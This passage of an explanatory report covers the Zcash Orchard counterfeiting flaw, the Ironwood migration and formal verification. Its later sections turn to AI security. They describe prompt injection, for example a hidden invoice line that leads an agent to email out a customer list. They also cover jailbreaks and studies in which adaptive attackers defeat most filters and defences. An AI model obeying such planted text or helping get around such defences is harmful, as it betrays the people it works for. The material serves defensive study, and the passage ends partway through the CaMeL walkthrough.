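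The same article cites the analyst Kyle du Plessis, who said a return to $530 would indicate that traders believed nobody had exploited the flaw. ZEC was trading at about $1,255 on 6 November. But traders can't check Orchard for forged coins any better than anyone else can, so the price reflects their confidence and isn't evidence of whether coins were forged.

### The turnstile in numbers

Suppose people have put 100 coins into a pool and a thief has forged 20 more inside it. The holders now have 120 coins in total, but the turnstile will let out only 100, so if everyone tries to withdraw, whoever withdraws last will lose out.

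| Order of leaving | Honest coins that get out | Forged coins that get out | Honest coins left behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest holders first | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | About 83 | About 17 | About 17 |
| Thief first | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Exactly 100 coins leave the pool in each case, so people outside it are safe from inflation. The last honest holders inside the pool may lose up to 20 coins. If the thief had forged 100 or more coins and withdrawn them first, the honest holders would lose everything.

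The turnstile counts coins but cannot distinguish forged coins from genuine ones. One of the first people to reply to the disclosure pointed out that a quick thief could therefore move forged coins to a new pool before the real owners moved theirs. ZODL's help page on the turnstile says that genuine coins will cross and that anything counterfeit will remain "stranded and unusable", but this is true only in the first row of the table.

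A thief also had four years in which to withdraw forged coins from Orchard. The turnstile was already in place during that time, but a withdrawal of forged coins would have looked like any other. On 11 June, for example, AMBCrypto reported that Arkham, a firm that tracks blockchain payments, had flagged a withdrawal of roughly 1% of all the ZEC in the pool. A nervous investor may well have made it, but the ledger can't show whether the coins were forged.

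### What Ironwood changed

The turnstile limited what could leave Orchard, but that was not enough, because payments inside the pool never pass through it. In the example, all 120 coins could have kept circulating in the pool for years, all equally spendable, while the public balance still showed 100. Nobody would have noticed the excess as long as few people wanted to leave at once.

ZODL and four other development groups proposed to end this with a new pool called Ironwood. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* explains the rules that took effect at block 3,428,143, on 28 July:

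1. Orchard accepts no more deposits.
2. Nobody can pay anyone else inside Orchard.
3. Coins can leave Orchard only by passing through the turnstile into Ironwood.

An excess coin in Orchard therefore can't buy anything unless it leaves, and no more coins can leave than people had put in. Anyone who runs the Zcash software can confirm this from the rules and the public balance before any user migrates. A common misunderstanding is that the supply would remain in doubt until everyone had migrated.

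Ironwood uses the corrected Orchard circuit, so the new pool is cryptographically much like the patched old one. Its main advantage is that it started empty, with a public record of everything that went in. The developers also commissioned more outside audits and a machine-checked proof of the design, which Orchard had lacked when it opened. Users kept their old addresses, and new shielded payments arrived in Ironwood automatically.

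The work took 60 days from Hornby's discovery. According to Josh Swihart, who runs ZODL, 51 developers merged 1,391 sets of changes and took no weekends off. Besides building the pool, they retired zcashd after a decade and wrote new wallets in the same period. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* reports that they also changed how the pool records coins so that owners might recover them if quantum computers ever break today's cryptography.

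There was a reasonable case for going more slowly. The June patch had already closed the hole, so no known flaw forced the developers to finish by July. Tired engineers who change many things at once make mistakes, and a mistake in Ironwood would affect the pool everyone was about to move into. A forum user had pointed out in June that a new pool brings risks as well as advantages. But every week of delay let any forged coins keep circulating in Orchard and gave their owner more time to take them out. The developers limited the risk by keeping the old cryptography, and Ironwood has its own turnstile, so a new forgery flaw there could not inflate the supply outside it. The extra features are harder to justify on an emergency timetable.

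### A turnstile made of software

The guarantee depends on the turnstile working. According to ZODL's account, the check runs whenever a computer adds a block, and it needs each pool's balance. If a flaw made that balance wrong or unavailable, the computer could not reliably check withdrawals against it.

Two of the other problems in the zcashd release of 1 June were in this bookkeeping. In the first, a miner could publish a block with an impossible entry for a shielded pool. On a computer running zcashd, the recorded total supply then disagreed with the pool balances, and the program shut down. When restarted, it would try the same block and shut down again. In the second, a block could change a pool's balance by an amount outside the permitted range. The program rejected the block but did not disconnect the sender, who could keep sending it until the disk was full.

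According to the Zcash project, neither flaw let extra coins out. Shutting down is also the safer way for such a check to fail, because a stopped computer approves nothing. But both errors were in the code that keeps the totals, and the developers found them only weeks before asking users to rely on those totals. A flaw that made the program skip the comparison would be much worse, because forged coins could then leave a pool without limit.

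### The promise at disclosure

When Wilcox, McGee and Hornby disclosed the flaw, they said the planned upgrade would let anyone verify the supply and "prove the non-existence of counterfeit Zcash in the Orchard pool". Ironwood lets anyone verify the supply, but it doesn't let them prove that the Orchard pool contains no counterfeit Zcash.

People outside the project also treated them as the same. The security writer Bruce Schneier was closer to the truth than a reader who disputed his post on the incident. Schneier had written that there was no way of knowing whether anyone had used the flaw to steal. The reader replied, in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026), that this was untrue because the upgrade would prove it one way or the other.

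Wilcox later said that people were confusing "No counterfeit coins were created" with "The current supply is sound", and that he was giving priority to the second, according to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*. He put the legitimate amount in Orchard at 4.5 million ZEC. Galaxy, a digital-asset financial firm, cites public trackers that showed only about 3.7 million in Orchard and Ironwood together on 30 July. The difference does not affect the rule, because the network enforces the balance in its own records rather than a figure someone posted.

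This priority is sensible because someone who accepts ZEC as payment mainly needs to know that there are no more than about 16 million coins now and will never be more than 21 million. Ironwood lets users prove only that excess coins can't circulate, which would be true even if a thief had made a billion of them. Wilcox was wrong to say, in the same discussion, that if there are no excess coins, Ironwood lets users prove that to themselves.

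The distinction matters most to people who still have coins in Orchard. ZODL tells them that their funds are safe and that there is no deadline for moving. That is correct if nobody forged coins, but if somebody did, the holders who wait longest bear the loss, and no one has said who would compensate them. Someone with 10 ZEC who sees a 1% chance of losing it all by moving last faces an expected loss of 0.1 ZEC. Moving also carries a privacy risk, because the amount is public. If someone once moved 37.4182 ZEC into Orchard from a public account and now moves exactly that much out, an observer can more easily connect the two transfers.

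### Who has moved, and what it can prove

Migration began quickly. Two days after Ironwood opened, trackers cited by Galaxy showed about 410,000 ZEC in the new pool and 3.29 million still in Orchard, so about a ninth of the total had moved.

By 26 November Ironwood held about 85% of all shielded ZEC, according to CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026). This differs from the share of Orchard's coins that have moved, because the total includes roughly 400,000 ZEC still in Sapling, and Ironwood also receives coins that were never in Orchard. As a rough estimate, if shielded ZEC still totalled about 4.1 million, as it did in July, about 615,000 was outside Ironwood. Subtracting Sapling's coins leaves roughly 200,000 in Orchard, or about 5% of what was there when Ironwood opened. If the total had grown to 5 million, about 350,000 would be left in Orchard.

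Migration could in principle expose a forgery. If Orchard's public balance reached zero while people still held coins there, the turnstile would block their withdrawals, revealing that someone had withdrawn too much. Until the balance reaches zero, the turnstile lets withdrawals through, however many forged coins have already left.

The balance may never reach zero. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* tells users to expect this, because some owners have lost their keys and their coins can never move. ZODL is right that a leftover balance is no sign of forgery, but it doesn't rule forgery out, because forged coins can leave in place of lost ones. Suppose that the owners of 10 of the 100 honest coins have lost their keys and that a thief has forged 4. The other 90 honest coins and the 4 forged coins leave, and the balance stops at 6, just as it would if owners had lost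 the keys to 6 coins and nobody had forged any. If no honest holder is ever refused, observers can conclude only that the forged coins that left did not outnumber the honest coins that stayed.

The number of coins never withdrawn from Orchard could be large. People have had less than five years to lose their keys, but the pool was far bigger than its predecessors. Sprout, Zcash's first pool, still held about 12,224 ZEC when an upgrade made them unspendable on 5 November (The Block, *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet*, 2026). If a similar amount is never withdrawn from Orchard, forged coins worth millions of dollars could have left the pool without depriving any holder who tried to withdraw.

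## How can outsiders check that a rebuilt system keeps its promises?

Independent verification means that people can check a guarantee without having to trust the system's builders or operators. Anyone who runs the Zcash software can confirm that no more coins leave Orchard than people put in. Confirming that the corrected circuit, which Ironwood also uses, has no other missing constraint is harder, since experts overlooked one for four years. Some kinds of evidence come much closer to independent verification than others.

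### How much trust each kind of evidence requires

The table begins with the evidence that requires the most trust in the builder.

| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builder's word | Nothing | The builder's honesty and skill |
| Private audit | At most, that an audit took place | The builder's choice of auditor and its summary of the findings |
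| Public audit | The scope, method and findings | The auditor's skill and thoroughness |
| Reproducible test | The result, by running the test again | That the test covers the cases that matter |
| Running check | The guarantee, each time the system acts | The software that does the checking |
| Machine-checked proof | Every step of the reasoning, for all cases | That the proof states the right property and describes the real code |

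People often act on the builder's word. In July 2026 Zooko Wilcox announced that developers were close to a mathematical proof that Zcash's latest pools had no undetectable counterfeiting flaws. The proof was unfinished, but ZEC rose more than 12% on the news, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026).

A public audit lets readers see what the auditors left out. For zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), two consultants spent a week in June reviewing the Orchard code and Halo 2, the library that makes and checks Orchard's proofs. They found nothing that endangered Orchard payments. At the client's direction, they skipped the library's SHA-256 component, which they say has serious known flaws. Orchard doesn't use that component, but other programs built on the library might. If the report had been private, the client could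 have announced a clean result without mentioning the exclusion.

Reproducible tests are better at demonstrating a flaw than at ruling one out. As zkSecurity explains, an honest wallet always fills in matching numbers, so ordinary tests pass even if the circuit lacks the constraint that requires the numbers to match. To expose the flaw, a tester has to think of the particular false input that the circuit would accept.

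The order of the last two rows is debatable, because a proof about an inaccurate copy of the code deserves less trust than a working check on the real system.

### A proof small enough to follow

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a specified model or program has a stated property. It has four parts:

- The specification states the property.
- The model describes the system in mathematical terms.
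- The proof derives the property from the model.
- The checker, a computer program, confirms every step.

Zcash's developers used Lean, a language for writing proofs, whose small core program, the kernel, does the checking.

Mitscha-Baude (2026), in *Clean*, introduces zkSecurity's verification software with a tiny circuit called isZero. It takes a number x and must output b, which is 1 if x is zero and 0 otherwise. That is the specification. The usual model adds a helper number y, which the wallet may choose freely, and two constraints:

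b = 1 − x × y

b × x = 0

If x is 5, an honest wallet chooses y = 1/5, which gives b = 0. The proof that nobody can cheat has two cases:

1. If x is zero, the first constraint makes b equal to 1, whatever y is.
2. If x is not zero, the second constraint holds only if b is 0.

These two lines cover every x and y a cheat might try, which no amount of testing could do. If the designers forget the second constraint, a cheat with x = 5 can choose y = 0, get b = 1, and so "prove" that 5 is zero. Anyone who attempts the formal proof will then get stuck at the second case and learn what is missing.

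A circuit can be faulty even when the proof about it is valid. The model may contain both constraints while the programmer wrote only one into the real circuit. Or the specification may require only that b is 1 when x is zero, which the faulty circuit satisfies. Lean would accept the proof in either case because it checks only that the stated property follows from the model.

### The Ironwood proof

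Project Tachyon, one of the groups that built Ironwood, set out to prove that the new pool can't contain the kind of undetectable counterfeiting flaw that Orchard had. The proof contains more than 2,700 theorems in Lean. An outsider can check it without reading every theorem, by running the checker on her own computer and then studying the main statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions.

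The Tachyon Foundation hired zkSecurity for the June audit, and much of that work went into a Lean proof about the Action circuit, which checks each Orchard payment. zkSecurity proved that any numbers satisfying the circuit's constraints describe a payment that meets the specification. Orchard's missing constraint had broken this property, called soundness. The team also proved completeness, meaning the circuit accepts every valid payment, so it won't stop honest users from spending their coins.

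The proof has no unfinished steps, but it relies on one axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The axiom states the number of points on the curve that Orchard uses for its arithmetic. Zcash's team has confirmed this number with other mathematical software, so the assumption is mild.

The audit began on 8 June, and zkSecurity published its report, with a complete first version of the circuit proof, on 14 July. Language models helped translate the circuit into Lean and write the proofs. The Block reports that Project Tachyon credits AI with reducing years of such work to weeks. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a similar process and point out that Lean's kernel checks every proof, however the AI produced it. Nobody has to trust the AI model, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

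The circuit proof covers the constraints, but not whether Halo 2 rejects every payment that breaks them. zkSecurity's consultants checked that part of Halo 2 by reading the code. Orchard's security also depends on certain calculations being too hard for an attacker, such as working out the multiplier from the result of a multiplication on the curve. Nobody has proved that this is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it.

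### What zkSecurity says its proof does not cover

zkSecurity's main caveat is that nothing mechanically connects its Lean circuits to the Rust code (Rust is a programming language) that Zcash runs. The team translated the circuits by hand with AI help. It told the models to follow the source closely but had no reliable way to enforce this, and it acknowledges that it might have verified different circuits from the ones Orchard uses. Nor did people write or review all the specifications of the smaller components. They did review and help write the one for the whole Action circuit.

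One of the audit's findings shows how a restriction added in translation can hide a flaw. Sinsemilla is a function that condenses a message into a point on the curve. If the message is empty, the real component doesn't constrain one of the point's two coordinates, so a dishonest user can change it. An attempt to prove the component sound should therefore fail. The language model that translated it restricted the input to messages with at least one piece, which excluded the flaw and allowed the proof to succeed. Orchard never uses an empty message, so the flaw doesn't put its payments at risk. zkSecurity's separate AI scanner flagged the flaw.

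zkSecurity still believes that its process would very probably have exposed any flaw in the circuit as a whole. There is some reason to agree, because an error in a small component should usually block the larger proofs that depend on it. But this doesn't help if the translation includes a constraint that the Rust code lacks. A good test would be to repeat the process on the code from before June 2026, without telling the models about the flaw, and see whether the proof fails.

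In mid-July, two weeks before Ironwood opened, zkSecurity was still working on a version that a machine could match to the real constraints. Yet by mid-June, Zcash's documentation (2026) already described the planned pool as running "a formally verified Orchard circuit". It also listed any further changes to the circuit as undecided. A proof applies to one version of a design, so changing the constraints later would mean checking the circuit again.

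### An earlier proof that missed the flaw

By early May 2026, weeks before Taylor Hornby found the missing constraint, the developer oxarbitrage had published Lean proofs about Orchard. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* describes six sets of proofs, from the underlying curves up to the components of the circuit, with every theorem checked by Lean.

| Part of the system | Examples of what oxarbitrage proved | Examples of what oxarbitrage assumed |
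| --- | --- | --- |
| Curves | Both are valid elliptic curves | How many points each has |
| Hash functions | A collision in Sinsemilla would solve a problem believed to be hard | Nobody can find collisions in Poseidon, another hash function |
| Signatures | Signatures made with a disguised key still verify | The curve has the expected number of points |
| Payment rules | Hidden amounts add up correctly | Nobody can find collisions in the tree that records coins |
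| Halo 2 components | Step-by-step multiplication gives the right answer | Halo 2 enforces the equalities that a circuit requires |

The theorem about multiplication concerns the component that had the flaw. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) traces the flaw to a single instruction in that component. The programmers used a command that writes the base into a cell of the circuit's worksheet, but they needed one that also forces the cell to equal the original base.

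The theorem's wording suggests why the proof missed the mistake. The theorem compares two ways of multiplying that appear to share a single base. In the earlier example, it would show only that 3 × 10 + 4 × 10 equals 7 × 10. The attack depended on a second copy of the base in the circuit, which a cheat could change from 10 to 3. If the model has only one base, it can't represent that attack.

The axioms were probably not to blame. The closest one states that Halo 2 enforces the equalities a circuit requires, but Orchard's programmers had never written the missing equality into the circuit. Proving the axiom wouldn't have revealed the omission. oxarbitrage published the full list of axioms to show what the proofs assume, which is good practice, but such a list can't include what the model leaves out.

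Another theorem doesn't rule out double spending, although oxarbitrage described it as proof that nobody can spend a coin twice. When someone spends a coin in Orchard, the wallet reveals a nullifier, a kind of serial number, and the network rejects any nullifier it has seen before. oxarbitrage proved that if two coins have the same nullifier under the same key, they also have the same hidden record, so different coins can't share a nullifier. To prevent double spending, the circuit must also ensure that each coin has only one nullifier.

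QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026) explains that the attack gave the same coin several nullifiers, each of which looked valid. The theorem also assumes that the key stays the same, but the flaw let an attacker bypass the check that ties a payment to the right key, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56057 · Crates.Io · Halo2 Gadgets+3* (2026). The theorem was therefore true but did not rule out the theft.

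Formal verification, a better method, was already available. Nethermind's *formal verification of halo2 circuits in lean*, from July 2025, describes proofs about another company's Halo 2 circuit, using software that extracts the circuit's actual constraints. Obi (2026), in *Grant Application*, asked Zcash's grants committee for $201,600 over 18 months to do the same for Orchard, and noted that nobody had yet done so. In May, Obi moved the multiplication component to the start of the schedule because it was the hardest. Its soundness proof was due in the second month and would probably have failed at the missing constraint. But Hornby and an AI model found the missing constraint first, so QuillAudits, which sells security audits, goes too far in calling formal verification "the only fix".

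### Where a proof can miss the real system

A proof shows only that a model of the system has a stated property. Anyone assessing the proof should therefore ask how that model relates to the running code and whether the property is what users need.

One way to make sure a model matches the code is to generate it from the code automatically. Klaus and colleagues use software that converts Rust programs into Lean, though an error in that software could make the model wrong. Another way is to prove properties of the finished program directly. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, did this for the unmodified machine code of the library that the messaging service Signal uses to encrypt messages. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. An outsider can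 use Lean to check the proof, but someone still has to read the specifications and processor descriptions.

Proving that code matches its specification doesn't show that the code is correct if the specification is wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) found that the specification of an encryption method in the libcrux library had computed a different function from the official US standard since its first version in August 2024. A completed proof would have confirmed that the code computed the wrong function. The library's developers had set their checker to accept the match between code and specification without proof, but their status page listed that part as verified.

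Sometimes no proof covers the faulty code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in code that nobody had verified. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which is in a public dispute with the libraries' makers, so his judgement of how serious the flaws are should be treated with some caution. But other projects have had similar problems. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discusses a bug in a proof system whose developers had announced that its core components were formally verified. The proofs established strong properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

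### What a proof used to cost

The best-known older case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that its code, about 8,700 lines of C, did what its specification required. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took about 20 person-years.

That expense made sense for a small program that changes slowly and that aircraft or medical devices may depend on, but it would make sense for few others. The original proof assumed that the hardware, some low-level code and the compiler, which turns C into machine code, worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program for some processors. The proof still did not cover how long operations take, so it couldn't rule out the leaks through processor timing that researchers disclosed in 2018.

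AI has made proofs much easier to write. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) describes a company publishing Lean proofs alongside a product release to show that its circuits omit no necessary constraint. But a person must still decide what the system ought to do and check that the specification requires it. If proofs continue to get easier to write, these tasks will make up more of the work, and a company in a hurry may be tempted to leave them to the AI as well.

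### Why Zcash needs both a proof and a running check

A proof can rule out a forgery in advance, while a running check detects the effect of a forgery whatever its cause. In 2010 someone exploited a flaw in Bitcoin to create 184 billion coins. Because Bitcoin's amounts are public, people noticed immediately and reversed the theft, as The Block recounts. Nobody could see such a forgery inside Ironwood, so the proof has to prevent it. If the proof has a gap, a running check called the turnstile still limits how many coins can leave.

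The turnstile can fail if the software that keeps the totals has a flaw. In June 2026, Runtime Verification's *Grant Application* proposed to formally verify the arithmetic in Zebra, one of Zcash's main programs, because every check of a transaction's balance relies on that arithmetic.

Suppose Ironwood's circuit has a 2% chance of allowing forgery despite the proof, and the turnstile has a 1% chance of a flaw that would let the extra coins out. If the two flaws are independent, the chance that forged coins could inflate the supply outside the pool is 0.02%. The real figure may be higher, because a misunderstanding shared by the developers could affect both. People who keep coins in Ironwood still face the full 2% risk, because a thief may withdraw before they do.

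## Can a flaw in an AI system be patched?

Once Taylor Hornby had reported the flaw in Orchard, engineers could find the missing constraint and add it. Some flaws in AI systems are just as easy to locate, because they are in the ordinary code around the model. When the flaw is in what the model has learned to do, engineers can block the attacks they have seen and make others less likely to work, but they can't yet show that the flaw is gone. If the model can spend money or send messages, it is safer to assume that someone will fool it and to limit what it can do when that happens.

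### Flaws in the code and flaws in the model

A furniture maker uses an AI assistant that reads suppliers' emails, looks up records and pays invoices. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools, the programs that let it act. One tool opens attachments and, because of a programmer's mistake, runs part of each file's name as a command. An attacker can take over the computer by sending a file with the right name. The tool's developers can patch this mistake as they would any other faulty code.

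*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun) cites a study that found 19 flaws of this severity in 11 frameworks for building agents. Each flaw let an attacker run code on the machine.

Suppose an AI assistant's tools have no programming mistakes, but an invoice it reads contains a line of white text on a white background telling it to email the customer list to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, every tool has worked as its programmers intended. In this kind of attack, called a prompt injection, a model follows instructions planted in text it reads. In a related attack, the jailbreak, users word a request so that the model gives help its makers trained it to refuse.

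Ordinary code can catch some of a model's mistakes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted source of code and to check its output before any tool acts on it. But a check can catch only output that breaks a written rule, so it may let through an email and attachment that the model should not have sent.

### Four ways to repair learned behaviour

An operator can respond to a flaw in the model's behaviour by pausing the whole system, as AI companies have sometimes done. There are also four main repairs that are less drastic.

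| Repair | How fast it is | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove tools or permissions | Immediate, once someone changes the settings | The model can still misuse the tools it keeps |
| Return to an earlier model | Quick, if the operator can still run the old one | Flaws that both versions share, and old flaws that the new version had fixed |
| Filter what goes in or comes out | Fairly quick, once engineers have examples of the attack | Attacks that look different from the examples |
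| Retrain the model on its failures | Usually the slowest, because the new model needs fresh testing | Attacks unlike those in the training examples |

Returning to an earlier model works best when an update introduced the flaw. It doesn't fix prompt injection, which affects old and new models, and it may make the problem worse. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a standard injection attack on several models in *AutoDojo*. The attack succeeded in 43% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of task, against GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and in 0.3% of cases against the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models come from different companies, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much protection an operator might lose by going back.

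A filter is a second program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything suspicious. The model stays the same, so engineers can update the filter without retesting everything the model does. Retraining changes the model's weights, which also affect its other behaviour, so a change that fixes one failure may cause another.

Removing a tool is the only one of the four whose effect doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. If the assistant can't send email, it can't be tricked into emailing out the customer list. But the furniture maker may have bought the assistant partly to answer suppliers' emails.

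### Blocking a kind of attack after one example

By 2024, some published defences against jailbreaks had failed within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies learn to repair their defences quickly instead of looking for a perfect one. They tested whether a company that had seen one successful jailbreak of a given kind could block the rest.

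"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" tested five ways to block six kinds of jailbreak on three models, including GPT-4o. For each kind, another language model took a single example and wrote up to 1,000 similar ones for the defences to use. The best defence was a filter trained on these examples. It cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, so about four would still work for every 1,000 that had worked before. For altered versions, such as a request in Morse code where the example had used a simpler cipher, the cut was 93.6%, which would leave 64 in 1,000.

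The extra examples accounted for much of the improvement, lowering the average success rate of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but the increase may be larger on other requests, because the researchers had trained the filter on requests from the same collection they used for the test.

Peng and colleagues acknowledged that their method works only if the company notices the first jailbreak, which they assumed it could do after the event. The method suits cases where one failure does little harm, since an attack has to succeed before the repair can begin. They also fixed the altered attacks in advance, so nobody in the experiment studied the new filter and looked for a way around it. They warned that attackers who knew about the method might do so.

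### What happens when attackers adapt

Two later studies tested defences against attackers who could revise an attack after seeing whether it worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, for some defences, inside information such as a filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues used a much weaker attacker, who did not know which defence was in place, saw only whether an attack had worked, and had six rounds to improve it.

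| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting, which marks off text that the model should not obey | As low as 1% | Above 95% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Meta SecAlign, which retrains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 28% (Ma and colleagues), 71% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Protect AI's filter | 7% | 15% (Ma and colleagues), above 90% (Nasr and colleagues) |

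The fixed-attack figures for the two filters and Ma and colleagues' adapted-attack figures are all for GPT-4o-mini. The two teams used different set-ups, so the strength of the attacker explains only part of the gap between their results. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who together broke every case in a selected set. The automated attack broke 69% of the same cases.

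These are worst cases, and an ordinary criminal may give up sooner. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence because they stop careless attackers. But a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a repair has closed the flaw, just as a patch that stops one exploit may leave its variants working. The attacker needs only a new wording, which is usually easier to find than a new route through a program.

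Neither study shows that retraining is useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the standard attack even without an added defence, and its training is a likely reason. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where training a model to resist attacks helped only when researchers kept generating new attacks against it as it learned, instead of relying on a fixed list of past failures.

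### AIR: incident response inside the agent

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system, also called AIR, that builds the incident cycle into agents themselves. Its rules are written in plain English. Each rule names the tool that triggers it, describes what counts as an incident, and gives the repair. One rule covers an agent that copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder.

1. After the agent runs a piece of code, it checks whether it has made such a copy.
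2. If so, it deletes the copy and confirms that no other sensitive file is exposed.
3. It abandons its original task.
4. It writes a new rule, a guardrail, that blocks any future plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

The researchers tested AIR on an agent that writes and runs code, one that acts in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave the agents dangerous tasks from existing collections, wrote the rules for each category of danger by hand, and judged the results by hand. Adding up the categories gives these totals.

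| Agent | Tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that AIR could repair | 535 |
| Simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

Xiao and colleagues report that AIR's success rates for detection, repair and prevention are above 90%. But the repair rate for the code agent excludes 445 of the 567 incidents because the researchers considered them irreversible, as when an agent publishes a private file online. AIR checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, so in such cases it can prevent a repeat but not the first loss.

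To see what each part contributed, the team first removed the written repair instructions, so the agent had to devise its own fixes. The share of incidents repaired fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and each repair took about 30% longer. This supports the ordinary security practice of writing playbooks before an incident.

They then ran a sample of tasks three times to measure the effect of the guardrails. With no guardrails, the code agent caused 54 incidents in 100 tasks, the home agent 67 in 100 and the browser agent 8 in 50. With the guardrails from the first run, the counts fell to 6, 5 and 1, and after another round of corrections to 0, 2 and 0. Each agent needed only 6 to 11 guardrails. Because each run repeated the same tasks, the results are good evidence that AIR prevents repeat incidents but weaker evidence about new dangers.

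AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but that is too few tasks to rule out a false alarm rate of 2% or 3%. The paper doesn't report how often the new guardrails blocked harmless plans. The checks made harmless tasks take about 40% longer. When GPT-5 rather than people wrote the rules, the detection rate for the code agent fell to 85%, and some of the repairs were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

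Nobody attacked AIR itself, which is the biggest gap in its evaluation. AIR relies on the agent's own model to detect incidents, so text that causes the model to do something harmful might also stop it from detecting the harm. Given the results for filters and retraining, AIR's figures are best read as its performance against accidents and unsophisticated attacks.

### Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

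In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning by David C, one of its technical directors. The warning compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website vulnerable to SQL injection inserts a visitor's text into a database command, so an attacker can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

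Current language models have no such separation. A model receives the owner's request and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, and predicts the next token. Engineers can mark the invoice as data or train the model to prioritize the owner's words, but nothing in the model enforces the difference. David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider doesn't have.

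This argument is based on how today's models work and may not hold for every possible model. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that no complete fix will come. Someone might design a model that enforces the boundary, or models may become so hard to fool that the remaining risk hardly matters. However, an attacker can keep trying. If each message has a 0.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 500 messages has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

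David C advises designing the system to limit the damage. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its powers should drop to what that person is allowed to do. The furniture maker wouldn't let an unknown supplier browse the customer list, so an assistant reading the supplier's email shouldn't be able to browse it either. He also suggests logging failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries. He says that if the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

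### Designs that restrict what text can cause

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn the same idea into six designs. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees while it depends on current models, so each design makes the agent less flexible.

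| Design | Restriction | What malicious text can still do | What the agent can't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Mislead the model if it is in the user's own request | Use one result to choose the next step |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email | Change course because of what it reads |
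| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified | Pass on free text from the documents |
| Dual model | One model has the tools and never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text and has no tools | Corrupt the answers of the model that reads it | Let the model with the tools judge the text for itself |
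| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data that the program handles | Deal with cases the program did not foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion | Fit the reply to the user's wording |

The protection can be only partial, as the second design shows. If the owner asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her business partner, the assistant plans two actions, reading the calendar and emailing the partner. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can still alter the schedule in the email, so the partner may turn up at the wrong place.

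### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich described in 2025, combines the dual-model and program-writing designs and also records where each piece of data came from. If the owner asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from her timber supplier, CaMeL could work as follows.

1. The first model reads only her request. It writes a program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
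2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the two values.
3. CaMeL labels each value with its source and with limits on its use.
4. Before the payment, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. The policy might accept an amount from an email but require the account number to come from the company's own list of suppliers.

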